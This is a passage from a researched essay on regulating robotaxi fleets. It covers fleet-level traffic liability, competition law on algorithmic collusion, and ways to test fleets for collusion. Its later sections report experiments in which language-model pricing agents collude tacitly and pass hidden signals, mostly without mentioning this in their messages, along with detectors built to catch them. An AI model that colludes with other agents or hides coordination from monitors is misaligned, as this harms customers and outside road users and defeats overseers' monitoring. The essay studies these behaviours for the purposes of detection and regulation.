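A robotaxi operator can see where all its cars are and hold some back with one instruction, so it seems fair to make the operator responsible for the total delay they cause, even when each car's share is lawful. Human taxi drivers queuing outside a stadium cause the same delay, and we don't punish them because each is only trying to earn a fare, but no taxi driver controls the queue.

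San Francisco wants the state to regulate robotaxis at the fleet level. SFMTA has asked that companies develop emergency plans in consultation with local agencies, test them in exercises, and expand them as their fleets grow. It also wants data on where cars stop and for how long, because officials can't tell from a list of separate incidents that several cars blocked traffic together. Waymo disagrees, and told the Public Utilities Commission that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issue for the current proceeding to address and that it had already identified the improvements it needed.

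Waymo's position would be stronger if the city could verify it. At a hearing in March 2026, the company apologised for the disruption, but its representatives declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote operators it had relative to the size of its fleet. The crowding in the car park on July 4 happened more than four months later.

### Whether fines change a fleet's behaviour

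San Francisco can still ticket a robotaxi for illegal parking, since a parking ticket doesn't need a driver. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that Waymo had received 589 such tickets in the city the previous year, with fines totaling about $65,000, or roughly $110 per ticket. This is a trivial cost for a company of its size.

The deterrent is even weaker if most illegal stops go unpunished. If the city tickets one in 100 of them, each stop costs the company $1.10 on average. An operator that saves more than that by stopping illegally near a passenger's door has a financial reason to keep doing it. Human delivery drivers face the same calculation, but each decides separately, and some will dislike breaking the law. A fleet operator can make the decision once, in software, for every car.

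The number of tickets alone is not enough to judge whether fines work, because a growing fleet can collect more tickets even if each car parks better. Researchers would need to compare tickets per stop or per mile before and after a change in the fine, with the same level of enforcement.

The school-bus citations are slightly better evidence, because the behaviour did change. But NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on October 17, 2025. Waymo's engineers were looking into the problem the same month, and the company's own monitoring had detected the first case three days before the first citation. The citations may have added some pressure, but the fear of hitting a child, the federal investigation and the bad publicity were stronger reasons to act. A robotaxi that blocks a lane for a minute at a time creates much less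 pressure of that kind.

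## Competing fleets and competition law

Traffic law can hold one operator responsible for its whole fleet. Competition law becomes relevant when the cars belong to rival companies and coordinate at the expense of passengers or another competitor. Collusion has a narrower meaning in competition law than in the cases discussed so far, because companies usually break the law only if they have agreed on something or been in contact. Cars could therefore learn to favour one another, and do so for years, without their owners doing anything unlawful. No court is known to have ruled on such a case, so the closest evidence comes from software that sets prices.

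### What counts as collusion in law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits separate parties from making agreements that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits companies from making agreements that restrict competition. It also covers "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate instead of competing, without reaching a full agreement.

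| Conduct | Example with two fleets | Usual legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Managers decide together what fares to charge | Unlawful under both laws |
| Exchange of sensitive information | Each operator tells the other its fares for next week | Can be unlawful by itself in the EU; American courts weigh its effects or treat it as evidence of an agreement |
| Tacit collusion | Each operator keeps fares high because the other matches every cut | Lawful under both if there was no contact |

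Tacit collusion can cost customers as much as a cartel. Two petrol stations facing each other across a road can see each other's prices, and if each finds that the other matches every cut within the hour, both may stop cutting. The law tolerates this largely because a court can't sensibly order a company to ignore its rivals' prices.

Coordination among a single company's cars normally falls outside both provisions, because a company can't make an agreement with itself. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that the same is true of a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary, and EU law treats corporate groups similarly. If one operator had owned all 30 colluding cars in the Monaco simulation, neither section 1 nor Article 101 would have applied. Separate rules on monopolies, section 2 of the Sherman Act and Article 102 of the treaty, limit what a dominant company may do alone.

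### A hypothetical case with three fleets

In this hypothetical, companies A, B and C run robotaxis in the same city. A and B train their cars separately. After some months, A's cars and B's cars open a gap for each other within two seconds, while C's cars have to wait eight seconds for one. C complains to a competition authority.

The authority could confirm the pattern by comparing how A's and B's cars treat different rivals in similar traffic. It would then have to prove that A and B had an agreement or, in Europe, at least a concerted practice, and that this restricted competition.

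There may be an innocent explanation. If C's cars hesitate before moving into a gap, letting one in takes longer than letting in a car from A or B. A and B could learn this independently and end up treating C the same way, just as two drivers who have never met may both avoid following a learner. The authority would have to rule this out before inferring an agreement.

### Whether learned behaviour can be an agreement

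If A's engineers notice the pattern in their logs and leave it alone because it saves time, an American court would probably still treat that as a decision A made by itself. But if an engineer at A tells someone at B that A will keep the pattern for as long as B does, and B goes along with this, the companies have an agreement, even though the cars learned the behaviour unprompted.

Under EU law, companies can be found to have colluded even if they only stayed silent. In the Eturas case, decided in 2016, the operator of a booking system shared by Lithuanian travel agencies sent them a message announcing a cap on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies which knew of the message could be presumed to have joined a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it. If a software supplier told A and B that its next update would make their cars favour each other, and both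 installed it without objecting, an authority could make a similar argument.

Cars that negotiate by radio raise a harder problem. When B's car requests a gap and A's car accepts, the two cars have agreed in the everyday sense, but only about one gap. Suppose they also learned to exchange messages about refusing gaps to C's cars. The authority could argue that a company is responsible for what its software arranges, much as it is responsible for a salesperson who fixes prices without telling the boss. A and B would reply that nobody at either company intended or knew of any arrangement. It's unclear which argument would win.

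### Sharing a supplier

An agreement would be easier to prove if A and B used the same driving software and its supplier pooled their data. The closest precedent is the US government's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to American landlords. The government alleged that the software relied on private information from competing landlords and had features that limited rent decreases.

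The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Requires RealPage to End the Sharing of Competitively Sensitive Information* describes the settlement the government proposed in November 2025. Under its terms, RealPage's software may no longer use competitors' private data when it generates rents, and RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old. The company must also remove or redesign the features that limited rent decreases, and accept a monitor. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage denies any wrongdoing.

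Renters filed their own lawsuits, and in October 2026 a court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*, a Swedish report from Realtid, says that the money comes from 41 property companies, which deny wrongdoing, and that the renters' case against RealPage continues. Because these defendants settled, the courts did not have to decide whether using the same software amounts to an agreement.

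The government seems to think it can. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) against the landlord Willow Bridge would forbid the company from agreeing with rivals, "expressly or tacitly", to use a particular pricing product. It would also bar Willow Bridge's own software from using other landlords' private data, even for training.

Those remedies would be hard to apply to driving. Year-old rent data are still useful for training a model, but a car needs the current positions of nearby vehicles. A court that found A and B at fault would have to restrict how their cars use live data rather than ban its use.

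California has gone further than the settlements with AB 325, a law in force since January 1, 2026. The California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025) defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price or "commercial term". Commercial terms include the level of service and availability. A shared program that decides whose robotaxi goes first affects journey times, so C could argue that it influences the level of service, though this would be a very broad reading of a law about pricing.

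Even if a court accepted that argument, C would have to show that A and B used the program as part of a conspiracy, or that someone coerced another company into following the program's recommendations. A supplier that threatened to withhold updates from any fleet that let C's cars in might be coercing its customers. Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that courts will have to decide what coercion means, and that AB 325 doesn't cover a company's own algorithm if the algorithm uses only that company's data. The law would therefore do little to help C in the original hypothetical, where A and B train separately.

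The law does make it easier to start a case. A complaint only has to make a conspiracy plausible, and doesn't have to include facts that tend to exclude independent action. That could matter to C, which might start with only its own cars' records. Cleary Gottlieb's lawyers doubt that the change is as large as it looks, because it's unclear how much the new standard differs from the federal one.

### Message standards as a defence

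A and B might say their cars simply follow a published standard for merging messages. Competition authorities generally welcome such standards, because cars of different makes couldn't cooperate without them. The European Commission's guidelines are favourable to standards that any interested company can help write and can use on fair terms.

This would be a good defence if A's and B's cars open a gap for any car that sends a valid request and C has chosen not to fit the equipment, but a weak one if C's cars send the same requests and are refused. In the manoeuvre messages that ETSI describes, the receiver may accept or refuse a request, so A and B couldn't cite the standard as their reason for refusing C in particular. A private extension to the standard that only A and B could use would make their position worse.

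Companies can also collude in meetings about technology. In 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had used technical meetings to agree not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. It fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million, while Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The case did not involve price fixing, so Article 101 could in principle cover an agreement about how cars drive.

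### What harm the authority would look for

Competition law protects C's passengers more than it protects C. Suppose a typical 20-minute trip includes ten merges. If every merge depended on a car from A or B, C's passengers would lose six extra seconds each time, or one minute per trip. At $20 an hour, that minute is worth 33 cents. But if A and B made up only 5% of traffic, the average loss per trip would be three seconds, worth less than two cents. C could offset that with a tiny fare cut, so competition would hardly suffer.

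The harm could be larger where robotaxis gather, such as in airport pick-up lanes. If C's cars regularly reached passengers too late there, C might stop serving the airport, and A and B could then charge more.

How much of this the authority must prove depends on the kind of agreement. American courts condemn price fixing without proof of its effects. They treat a joint refusal to deal with a rival the same way only in limited cases, mainly when the group controls something the rival needs to compete. Under Article 101, the authority doesn't have to prove effects if the agreement is harmful enough by its nature. A and B could claim an exemption if their cooperation brought benefits they shared with consumers, but they would have to explain why their cars couldn't merge smoothly with each other and also let C in.

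Harm to human drivers who get stuck behind a merge would probably not count under competition law, because they aren't customers in the market for rides. They may still be the main losers from collusion in the wider sense.

### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

Researchers have tested whether learning software can collude without an agreement in experiments on pricing. In the best-known experiment, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) simulated sellers that repeatedly set prices using Q-learning. Q-learning extends the updating rule from the earlier junction example so that each estimate also includes the rewards expected later. The sellers could observe one another's past prices but couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to collude.

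The sellers learned to charge more than the competitive price, at which no seller could gain in a single round by changing only its own price. They also learned to punish price cuts, which gives a seller that expects punishment a reason not to cut. When one seller cut its price, the other responded with low prices for several rounds, and then both gradually raised their prices again.

To see why punishment works, suppose that two sellers each earn $10 a day at a high price and $6 at the competitive price. A seller that undercuts the other earns $15 for one day, after which both charge the competitive price for good. It gains $5 once and loses $4 on every later day. Keeping the price high is worthwhile if

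gain from cheating ≤ loss in each later round × δ / (1 − δ)

where δ is the value that a seller puts on the next round's profit compared with this round's. Here δ has to be at least 5/9, or about 0.56, so collusion lasts only if both sellers care enough about the future.

Critics of this laboratory result usually object that the learners needed hundreds of thousands of rounds. 500,000 rounds would take 57 years at one price change an hour. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, add that competitors could easily exploit such algorithms. The simulated market is also far simpler than a real one.

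A study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) is harder to dismiss because it uses real prices. As *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) summarises it, profit margins rose in places with two competing stations when both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. If the software had only helped stations judge demand, margins should also have risen for a single adopter. But the researchers had to infer which stations used the software from changes in their pricing. Nor can we tell from higher margins whether the programs learned to punish price cuts or just followed simple matching rules.

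Language models remove the need for long training. Fish and colleagues had two of them run competing firms, with plain instructions to maximise long-term profit. The models could communicate only through their prices, but they quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions raised prices further. When the researchers inserted a passage about avoiding price wars into a model's reasoning, it charged more, which suggests that concern about retaliation contributed to the high prices. A revised version of the paper from August 2026 reports that the results also hold with the newer GPT-5.2.

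Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how well collusion among AI agents holds up when sellers differ. They used the open model DeepSeek-R1 and made sellers "patient" or "short-sighted" by telling them to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | About 0% |
| Two patient | 22% |
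| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to rivals' past prices | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

Most differences between the sellers weakened collusion, although a difference in model size did not. But Fish and colleagues report that their results held when firms used different kinds of pricing agent, so it's unclear how much variety protects against collusion. The jump to 36% with three sellers is also odd, because economists usually expect collusion to get harder as sellers are added. Still, a city with two or three robotaxi companies would resemble the markets in which these models colluded most.

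### Why cars differ from sellers

By the same formula, tacit collusion should be much harder for individual cars. Suppose that letting another car in delays a car by two seconds and being let in saves it six, and that two cars are equally likely to be the one merging whenever they meet. Cooperation then saves each car an average of two seconds per meeting. A car that refuses saves two seconds now but loses an average of two at every later meeting, if the other car has a record of the refusal. Cooperation therefore lasts only if δ, the chance that the two cars will meet again, is at least one half. In a large city, the chance is rarely close to that.

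Two fleets meet all the time, even if the same two cars don't. If B's whole fleet stopped making way whenever A's cars refused to, A would lose time every day. But the car that refused would still save its two seconds, and the retaliation would fall on other cars from A, perhaps weeks later, after B had updated its software. Ordinary training in a simulator wouldn't teach A's cars to avoid provoking this retaliation. They would learn to do so only if A trained them on the fleet's results over a long period, in traffic where B's cars actually responded.

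Sellers can also see a rival's price directly, whereas a car's failure to make way is ambiguous. The car may not have detected the request, or it may have had a cyclist beside it.

Rival robotaxi companies also have much less to gain from colluding on merges than on fares. A 22% increase on a $15 fare is worth $3.30 to the company. A merge that saves a passenger six seconds is worth about three cents if the passenger's time is valued at $20 an hour, and the company can collect that only if passengers notice and pay for faster trips.

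### Robotaxi fares

Obi (2026), a price-comparison app, found that the average ride in San Francisco became 41% more expensive with Tesla, 18% with Waymo, 12% with Lyft and 5% with Uber between December 2025 and the spring of 2026. These increases are not evidence of an agreement. Tesla had started with very low fares to attract riders, and its rides still cost about half as much as Waymo's. The average price per mile fell slightly at Uber and Lyft because people took longer trips.

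American regulators are investigating ride-hailing prices, but their focus is companies' use of personal data. On October 28, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered nine companies, including Uber and Lyft, to explain how they use such data to set prices and pay, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal* (2026). Waymo and Tesla are not among the nine. The FTC can conduct this type of study without a specific law-enforcement purpose, but National Law Review's *Federal Trade Commission Issues New 6(b) Orders for an Up-Close and Personal* (2026) notes that such studies typically lead to investigations and lawsuits.

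Personalized prices may make tacit collusion harder. Jalopnik's *Here's What Consumer Reports Found Out When It Looked Into Uber's AI* describes a test in which volunteers requested quotes from Uber and Lyft for the same journeys at nearly the same time. The median gap between the highest and lowest quote was 42.4%, although Uber says prices can change within seconds. When quotes vary that much, a rival can't easily tell a deliberate price cut from an ordinary discount. Apps like Obi's, which collect quotes from every company, could make deliberate cuts easier to spot.

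## Testing a fleet for collusion and preventing it

In the hypothetical case of three fleets, Company C knew only that its rivals let each other's cars in after two seconds and Company C's cars in after eight. An outside examiner needs to know whether the rivals gain because their cars act together, and whether outsiders are worse off as a result. To find out, the examiner must compare the cars' behaviour with traffic in which they can't act together, or with the way they treat other road users. Looking for lies or offences would help little, because all the messages behind the pattern may have been true and all the manoeuvres lawful.

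### Switching off the messages

Testers can run the same vehicles through the same traffic with and without their messages, and compare average trip times for group members and outsiders. If members' trips take longer without the messages and outsiders' trips get shorter, the messages were shifting delay onto outsiders. If trips take longer for both, the messages were helping both groups.

The examiner should switch off the cars' messages in simulation or on a closed track, because a car that loses its hazard warnings on a public road may crash. Losing these warnings can also distort the result. A car that no longer receives warnings about queues may approach every bend more slowly and hold up the drivers behind it. That delay would hide any harm the messages had been doing to those drivers. To avoid this, the examiner can leave the hazard warnings on and silence only the requests and replies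 about manoeuvres. Cars that have always had messages may also drive badly without them. Retraining the cars would solve this, but the examiner would then be testing different software from that used on the road.

The test misses any coordination that doesn't depend on messages. In the Monaco simulation, removing the colluders' private messages reduced the harm to outsiders by only about a third, and even that reduction could have been due to chance. For a robotaxi fleet, the examiner would also have to block the instructions that pass through the operator's servers.

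### Replacing members with strangers

Cars that learn together may settle on a convention that works only among themselves, like the "north goes first" habit. To find such a convention, the examiner stops all learning, replaces some of these cars with others trained separately for the same task, and measures how much of the group's advantage over outsiders disappears.

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) ran this test on pricing software. They repeated Calvano and colleagues' experiment, training 1,024 pairs of simulated sellers and then freezing what they had learned. They scored prices on an index that is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. The original pairs averaged 0.669. When the researchers matched sellers from different pairs at random, the average fell to 0.134. It fell just as far when the two sellers came from pairs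 that had settled on the same price, so the high prices depended on each seller being matched with the partner it had trained with.

With cars, the examiner also has to look at the outsiders, because useful conventions break down too when strangers arrive.

| Members after the swap | Outsiders after the swap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Slower | Faster | The convention helped members at outsiders' expense |
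| Slower | Slower | The convention helped everyone |
| No change | No change | The cars had no convention of their own, or the strangers learned the same one |

The replacements may simply be worse drivers. The examiner can check this by testing them alongside the partners they trained with. If they drive well with those partners, the mismatch explains the change.

A swap won't reveal a harmful habit that each car would learn by itself. Cars that always claim to be ten vehicles can do so with any partners, and a replacement trained with the same reward might do the same. Some learned collusion also survives a change of partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite work by Eschenbaum and colleagues in which sellers that could see only their own last price kept colluding in new pairings. The result of a swap test also applies only to software that has stopped learning. When Calvano and colleagues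 let their sellers continue learning after a swap, the extra profit fell from 85% of the maximum to about 20%, then partly recovered.

An examiner who provokes a fleet to see whether it retaliates, for example by having a test car refuse to make way, should also test how it responds to generosity. If the cars respond the same way to both, the response isn't evidence of retaliation. The pricing results show why this comparison is needed. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced one seller to cut its price, the other usually cut too, and prices returned to their old pattern in 1,006 of the 1,024 pairs. Calvano and colleagues had interpreted this kind of response as punishment followed by forgiveness. But forcing a seller to *raise* its price, which helps its rival, provoked a similar price cut in 960 pairs. In 914 pairs, prices ended up in the same pattern from every possible starting point,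 so their return wasn't evidence of punishment.

### Comparing matched encounters

An examiner who can't alter the cars can still record how often a car yields, how large a gap it leaves and how long the other car waits. The examiner then compares encounters that match in place, speed, traffic and equipment.

Simply comparing waiting times isn't enough to show collusion, since vehicles outside the fleet may wait longer for other reasons. The hypothetical example below gives average waits for a gap, in seconds.

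| Who makes room | Fleet car merging | Outsider merging | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet car | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Other driver | 5 | 9 | 4 |

Fleet cars let one another in six seconds sooner than they let outsiders in. But other drivers, who have no reason to favour the fleet, also let its cars in four seconds sooner than outsiders, perhaps because fleet cars merge more decisively. The fleet's treatment of outsiders can therefore explain only the remaining two seconds. Even that difference may not be collusion if two fleet cars can safely accept a smaller gap because each predicts the other's braking. In simulation, the examiner can settle this by repeating the same merge and changing only the identity the merging car broadcasts.

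The choice of encounters also matters. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) selects test cases in which the learners' behaviour is stable and each learner could gain by departing from it. A merge on an empty road fails the second condition because a fleet car loses nothing by making room, so testers learn little from it about how the car would behave in a queue.

The examiner should look for unequal treatment rather than cars that act alike. In *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026) trained twelve simulated agents separately, each to copy one of three fixed rules. Agents with the same rule agreed 98.4% of the time, although they had never exchanged information or shared a reward. Two standard methods for finding groups from behaviour wrongly detected three perfect coalitions. Cars running identical software could easily cause the same false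 alarm.

Comparing matched encounters also misses harm to drivers who never meet one of the fleet's cars, such as the delays the fleet can cause by filling the best streets.

### Finding a fleet in traffic counts

Some theory on route choice deals with vehicles directly. In *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games*, Jamróz and Kucharski (2025) prove that a city that counts all the cars on each route can work out how many on each route belong to a fleet, under certain conditions. The city must know the fleet's size and goal, the fleet must give more weight to its own travel time than to human drivers', and travel times must rise with traffic in a sufficiently regular way.

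The earlier roads A and B show how this works. Road A takes 10 minutes plus one for each car on it, and road B always takes 32. Suppose a selfish fleet uses both roads and the city counts 18 cars on A, so trips there take 28 minutes. The fleet stops adding cars to A when the travel time there, plus the total delay one more car would cause its own cars, reaches 32 minutes. With *f* fleet cars on A, that delay is *f* minutes, so 28 + *f* = 32, and four of the 18 cars belong to the fleet.

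A fleet that minimised everyone's travel time would bring the total on A to 11 whether it had to add two cars or ten. A city could not then infer the fleet's share from the count, but it has little reason to search for a fleet that acts in everyone's interest.

This falls well short of a test for collusion. The city has to know the fleet's goal in advance, which is much of what an examiner wants to find out. If the city wrongly assumes there is a selfish fleet, 18 cars on road A might only mean that some people prefer road B. The theorem also assumes that the fleet correctly predicts human choices each day. Jamróz and Kucharski leave detecting individual fleet vehicles to later work. They mention earlier research on recognising platoons from how vehicles follow one another, but driving in a platoon isn't evidence of harm.

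### Reading the software's internal state

Newer methods look for collusion inside the learning software. Berg and colleagues measure how much one agent's internal state reveals about another's, then divide the agents into groups where those links are weakest. The method correctly found no coalitions among agents that had only copied the same rules. In another experiment, they split twelve learners into three groups and rewarded each learner for acting like the others in its group. The method cleanly separated one group from the rest in four of five training runs and found all six pairs within the groups in every run. When two agents changed groups, the method detected the change, even though rewards soon returned to their earlier level.

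However, the learners in each group also received the same target as input, and the paper's control shows that shared inputs alone can make agents look linked. Cars on the same street detect the same traffic, so an examiner would have to give each car a separate scene before measuring whether they are linked.

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) trains detectors on the internal activity of language models told to collude, then tests them on a blackjack game in which colluding models pass hidden signals. A detector scores 1 if it ranks every colluding run above every honest one, and 0.5 if it does no better than chance. The best detector for each of four models scored between 0.99 and 1.00. A separate language model that read only the transcripts caught 11 of 20 colluding runs, even when given some examples.

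Rose and colleagues report that the detectors worked less well, with only partial success, when collusion arose without instructions, which is the case that matters most for vehicles. In one such setting, the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 colluding episodes, so someone reading their messages would have missed nearly all of the collusion.

*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) describes a detector that needs no labelled examples of collusion. On one set of tasks, its advantage over chance was 85% as large as that of trained detectors. The detector requires all the agents to run the same model and have the same role, which would suit a fleet with a single operator. But this work, too, is on language models, and nobody appears to have tried any of these internal detectors on vehicles.

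### How many trips a test needs

Suppose the examiner wants to detect the 1.7% increase in human drivers' travel times that Psarou and colleagues found in their Ingolstadt simulation. On a 20-minute trip, this is 0.34 minutes, or about 20 seconds. If trips vary with a standard deviation of 6 minutes, the number needed in each condition is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 6² / 0.34² ≈ 4,900

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real increase of this size. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many trips.

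The formula assumes that trips are independent, but rain or a football match slows everybody on the same day. If the correlation between trips on one day is ρ and the examiner records *m* trips a day, the number of trips needed grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 100 trips a day and a correlation of 0.05, the examiner needs about 29,000 trips per condition, or 291 days. Recording 1,000 trips a day shortens this only to about 249 days, because extra trips on the same day add little information.

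A simulation can run the same day under both conditions. If each trip's times under the two conditions have a correlation of 0.9, about 490 pairs are enough. But these pairs would only show how one trained fleet behaves. To judge a training method, the examiner has to train several fleets and count each as one observation. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) follows this rule with trading and pricing agents, counting each session of up to 100 rounds as one observation.

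Comparing matched encounters takes far less data because it measures the behaviour itself rather than a small change in a long trip. The examiner needs about 280 encounters of each of the four kinds to detect the two unexplained seconds in the merging example, if the standard deviation is 6 seconds. A busy fleet might produce that many in a day, but the examiner should still spread them over several days.

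### What regulators can demand

Which test to use depends on what an authority can see. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) contrasts an authority that has the code, training data and full price history with one that has only part of the price history. Authorities that oversee vehicles are closer to the second case.

| | Routine reports | Information on demand |
|---|---|---|
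| United States | Crashes, to NHTSA; long stops, to California | Records for a safety-defect investigation (NHTSA); business information for a study or competition case (FTC) |
| European Union | Safety-related events, to the authority that approved the type of automated vehicle | Documents and data for a competition investigation (European Commission) |
| United Kingdom | Whatever the conditions of a company's authorisation specify | Information from authorised companies and licensed operators under the Automated Vehicles Act; documents for a competition investigation |

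The FTC's power to order studies may be the most useful of these, because it doesn't require the agency to suspect anyone. The British powers could go further, because ministers can write reporting duties into the authorisation. But in 2025 the government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how it will use those powers.

None of the routine reports covers ordinary merges in which nobody crashes or stops for long. To study these, an examiner would need a record of which car asked for a gap, which refused, and how long the other car waited. If 1,000 cars each logged 50 encounters a day at 100 bytes per encounter, the fleet would produce only five megabytes a day. The examiner would also need the operator's instructions to its cars, the rewards used in training, and the authority to order tests with altered messages or replaced software.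 Most vehicles outside the fleet send no data, so the examiner would still have to get their delays from the fleet's sensors or roadside counts.

Records of behaviour can be ambiguous to an examiner who does not know a company's costs. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) finds that a regulator who knows very little about a seller's costs may fail to detect prices above the competitive level. Similarly, when a car does not open a gap for another vehicle, the examiner has to know whether it is saving time for its fleet or sparing a standing passenger a hard stop.

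Operators can reasonably object to handing over data that reveal how their software works. An independent laboratory could run the tests and publish only the results, but someone would have to pay for the testing and make sure the operator submitted the same software it uses on the road.

### Why a ban on messages would fail

Banning communication between cars would remove the warnings they need most. In Cui and colleagues' simulation, cars that did not communicate usually crashed when another car ran a red light. At the high end, NHTSA estimated that two V2V features would save more than 1,000 lives a year.

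A ban also would not stop cars from learning to coordinate by watching one another. The selfish cars in Csömör's simulation sent no messages, yet they saved time while human drivers lost it. The pricing agents could respond only to each other's prices. Cars from one fleet would also still share software and a server. A ban on only direct radio messages would push coordination onto the server, the channel that outsiders find hardest to inspect.

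### Limits on what the messages contain

A regulator could instead allow only a fixed vocabulary for negotiating manoeuvres. This would make logs readable and prevent fleets from developing private codes, but it would also stop cars from using efficient signals that nobody had thought to include. Shared sensor data are too varied for a fixed vocabulary, so the rule would have to exempt them.

A fixed vocabulary can still carry hidden information. If a standard allows two equivalent ways to request a gap, a fleet's cars can learn to use one of them and recognise each other by it. Allowing only one form for each meaning removes that signal, though cars could still identify each other by the timing of a message or a slight change of speed.

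Removing the fleet's identity from messages would make it harder for cars to favour others in their fleet, but cars also couldn't tell whether five matching reports of a hidden obstacle came from five companies or one. As a compromise, cars could name their operator when reporting objects but not when requesting a gap. This would work only partly, because a receiver can link the two kinds of message if they come from the same spot, and a camera can recognise a robotaxi by the sensors on its roof.

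### Changes to what the cars learn

Rewards that count outsiders' time address the motive for collusion rather than the means. Psarou and colleagues' marginal-cost reward removed about a third of the loss to human drivers in Ingolstadt, but it takes a lot of computation and works only with a small weight. An operator might also refuse to use it because selfish competitors would benefit. Regulators could address this by making the reward a condition of every operator's permit. They would still have to check the results, since the Csömör cars that were rewarded for shortening everyone's trips made traffic slower.

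Varied software would break up conventions that depend on familiar partners, like those in the pricing experiment. Hammond and colleagues cite work by Abada and Lambin, who reduced collusion by making algorithms learn separately or by intervening while they learned. But separate learning has limits on the road. Each car in Csömör learned separately, and the selfish ones all found that they benefited from taking the best routes. Varied software would not remove that shared incentive.

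Running several versions of the software also makes safety harder to establish. Waymo's crash rate in the IIHS study was based on 64 crashes over about 50 million miles. If four versions had shared those miles equally, each would have had about 16 crashes, and the margin of error for each version's rate would have doubled. Cars with separately trained software may also clash at junctions. An operator could limit both problems by varying only how its cars negotiate and choose routes, while keeping the same software for braking and detecting pedestrians.

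### Charges for delay

A road charge doesn't require anyone to prove collusion. It makes a fleet pay for the delay it causes, whether its cars coordinated by message, learned by observation or simply had a good map. If one more car on road A would delay 20 other cars by a minute each, and each car's delay is valued at $20 an hour, the charge would be $6.67.

That charge would be too high for a fleet. The operator already takes account of delays to its own cars, so charging it for all 20 would count those delays twice. If five of the 20 cars belong to the fleet, the correct charge is $5, for the delay to the other 15. To set this charge, the authority has to know where the fleet's cars are, which raises the same problem of access to data.

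Passengers would probably pay much of the charge through higher fares, which would burden poorer people most. The city could use the revenue to improve buses or reduce other transport charges. A fixed price for busy streets at busy times would be easier to run than one that changes with every car, but less accurate. Neither scheme would do much about a car that refuses to leave a gap for another, because the delay is too brief and local to price.

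### Approval tests and staged deployment

Hammond and colleagues point out that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. Before approving a fleet, a regulator could require all three tests in simulations with other companies' software and varied models of human drivers. Companies may be reluctant to let a rival's cars train against their software, but a laboratory could run the programs together without revealing either one's code.

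Simulated people remain a weak point because they may tolerate delays that would make real drivers cut in. A fleet might also learn to do well in the approval scenarios without behaving well elsewhere. The regulator can keep some scenarios secret and later compare the predictions with road data, which Hammond and colleagues also recommend.

Staged deployment provides those data while the fleet is still small enough to correct. But a small trial can't establish how a large fleet will behave. In Jamróz and colleagues' route simulation, a selfish fleet harmed human drivers until it made up about a quarter of all cars, and then it benefited them. Other effects could change from benefit to harm as a fleet grows, so the regulator has to repeat the tests at each fleet size.

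The conditions for stopping should use something that an examiner can measure quickly. Average trip times are a poor choice, because a 1.7% increase could take most of a year to detect. Unequal waits in matched merges would show up much sooner. The regulator should also fix the number of checks in advance, because repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If the regulator tested each week's data separately at the 5% level, an innocent fleet would have a 93% chance of at least one alarm in a year. Rose and colleagues make the same point about detectors that keep collecting data until the result crosses a fixed threshold.

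After an alarm, the operator could keep the service running but return to the previous software or keep the fleet at its current size while it explains the result. If the fleet has 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, as IIHS found for Waymo, taking it off the road may cause more injuries, including among other road users. Two extra seconds at a merge could be a reason to limit the fleet's growth, but hardly a reason to remove it.
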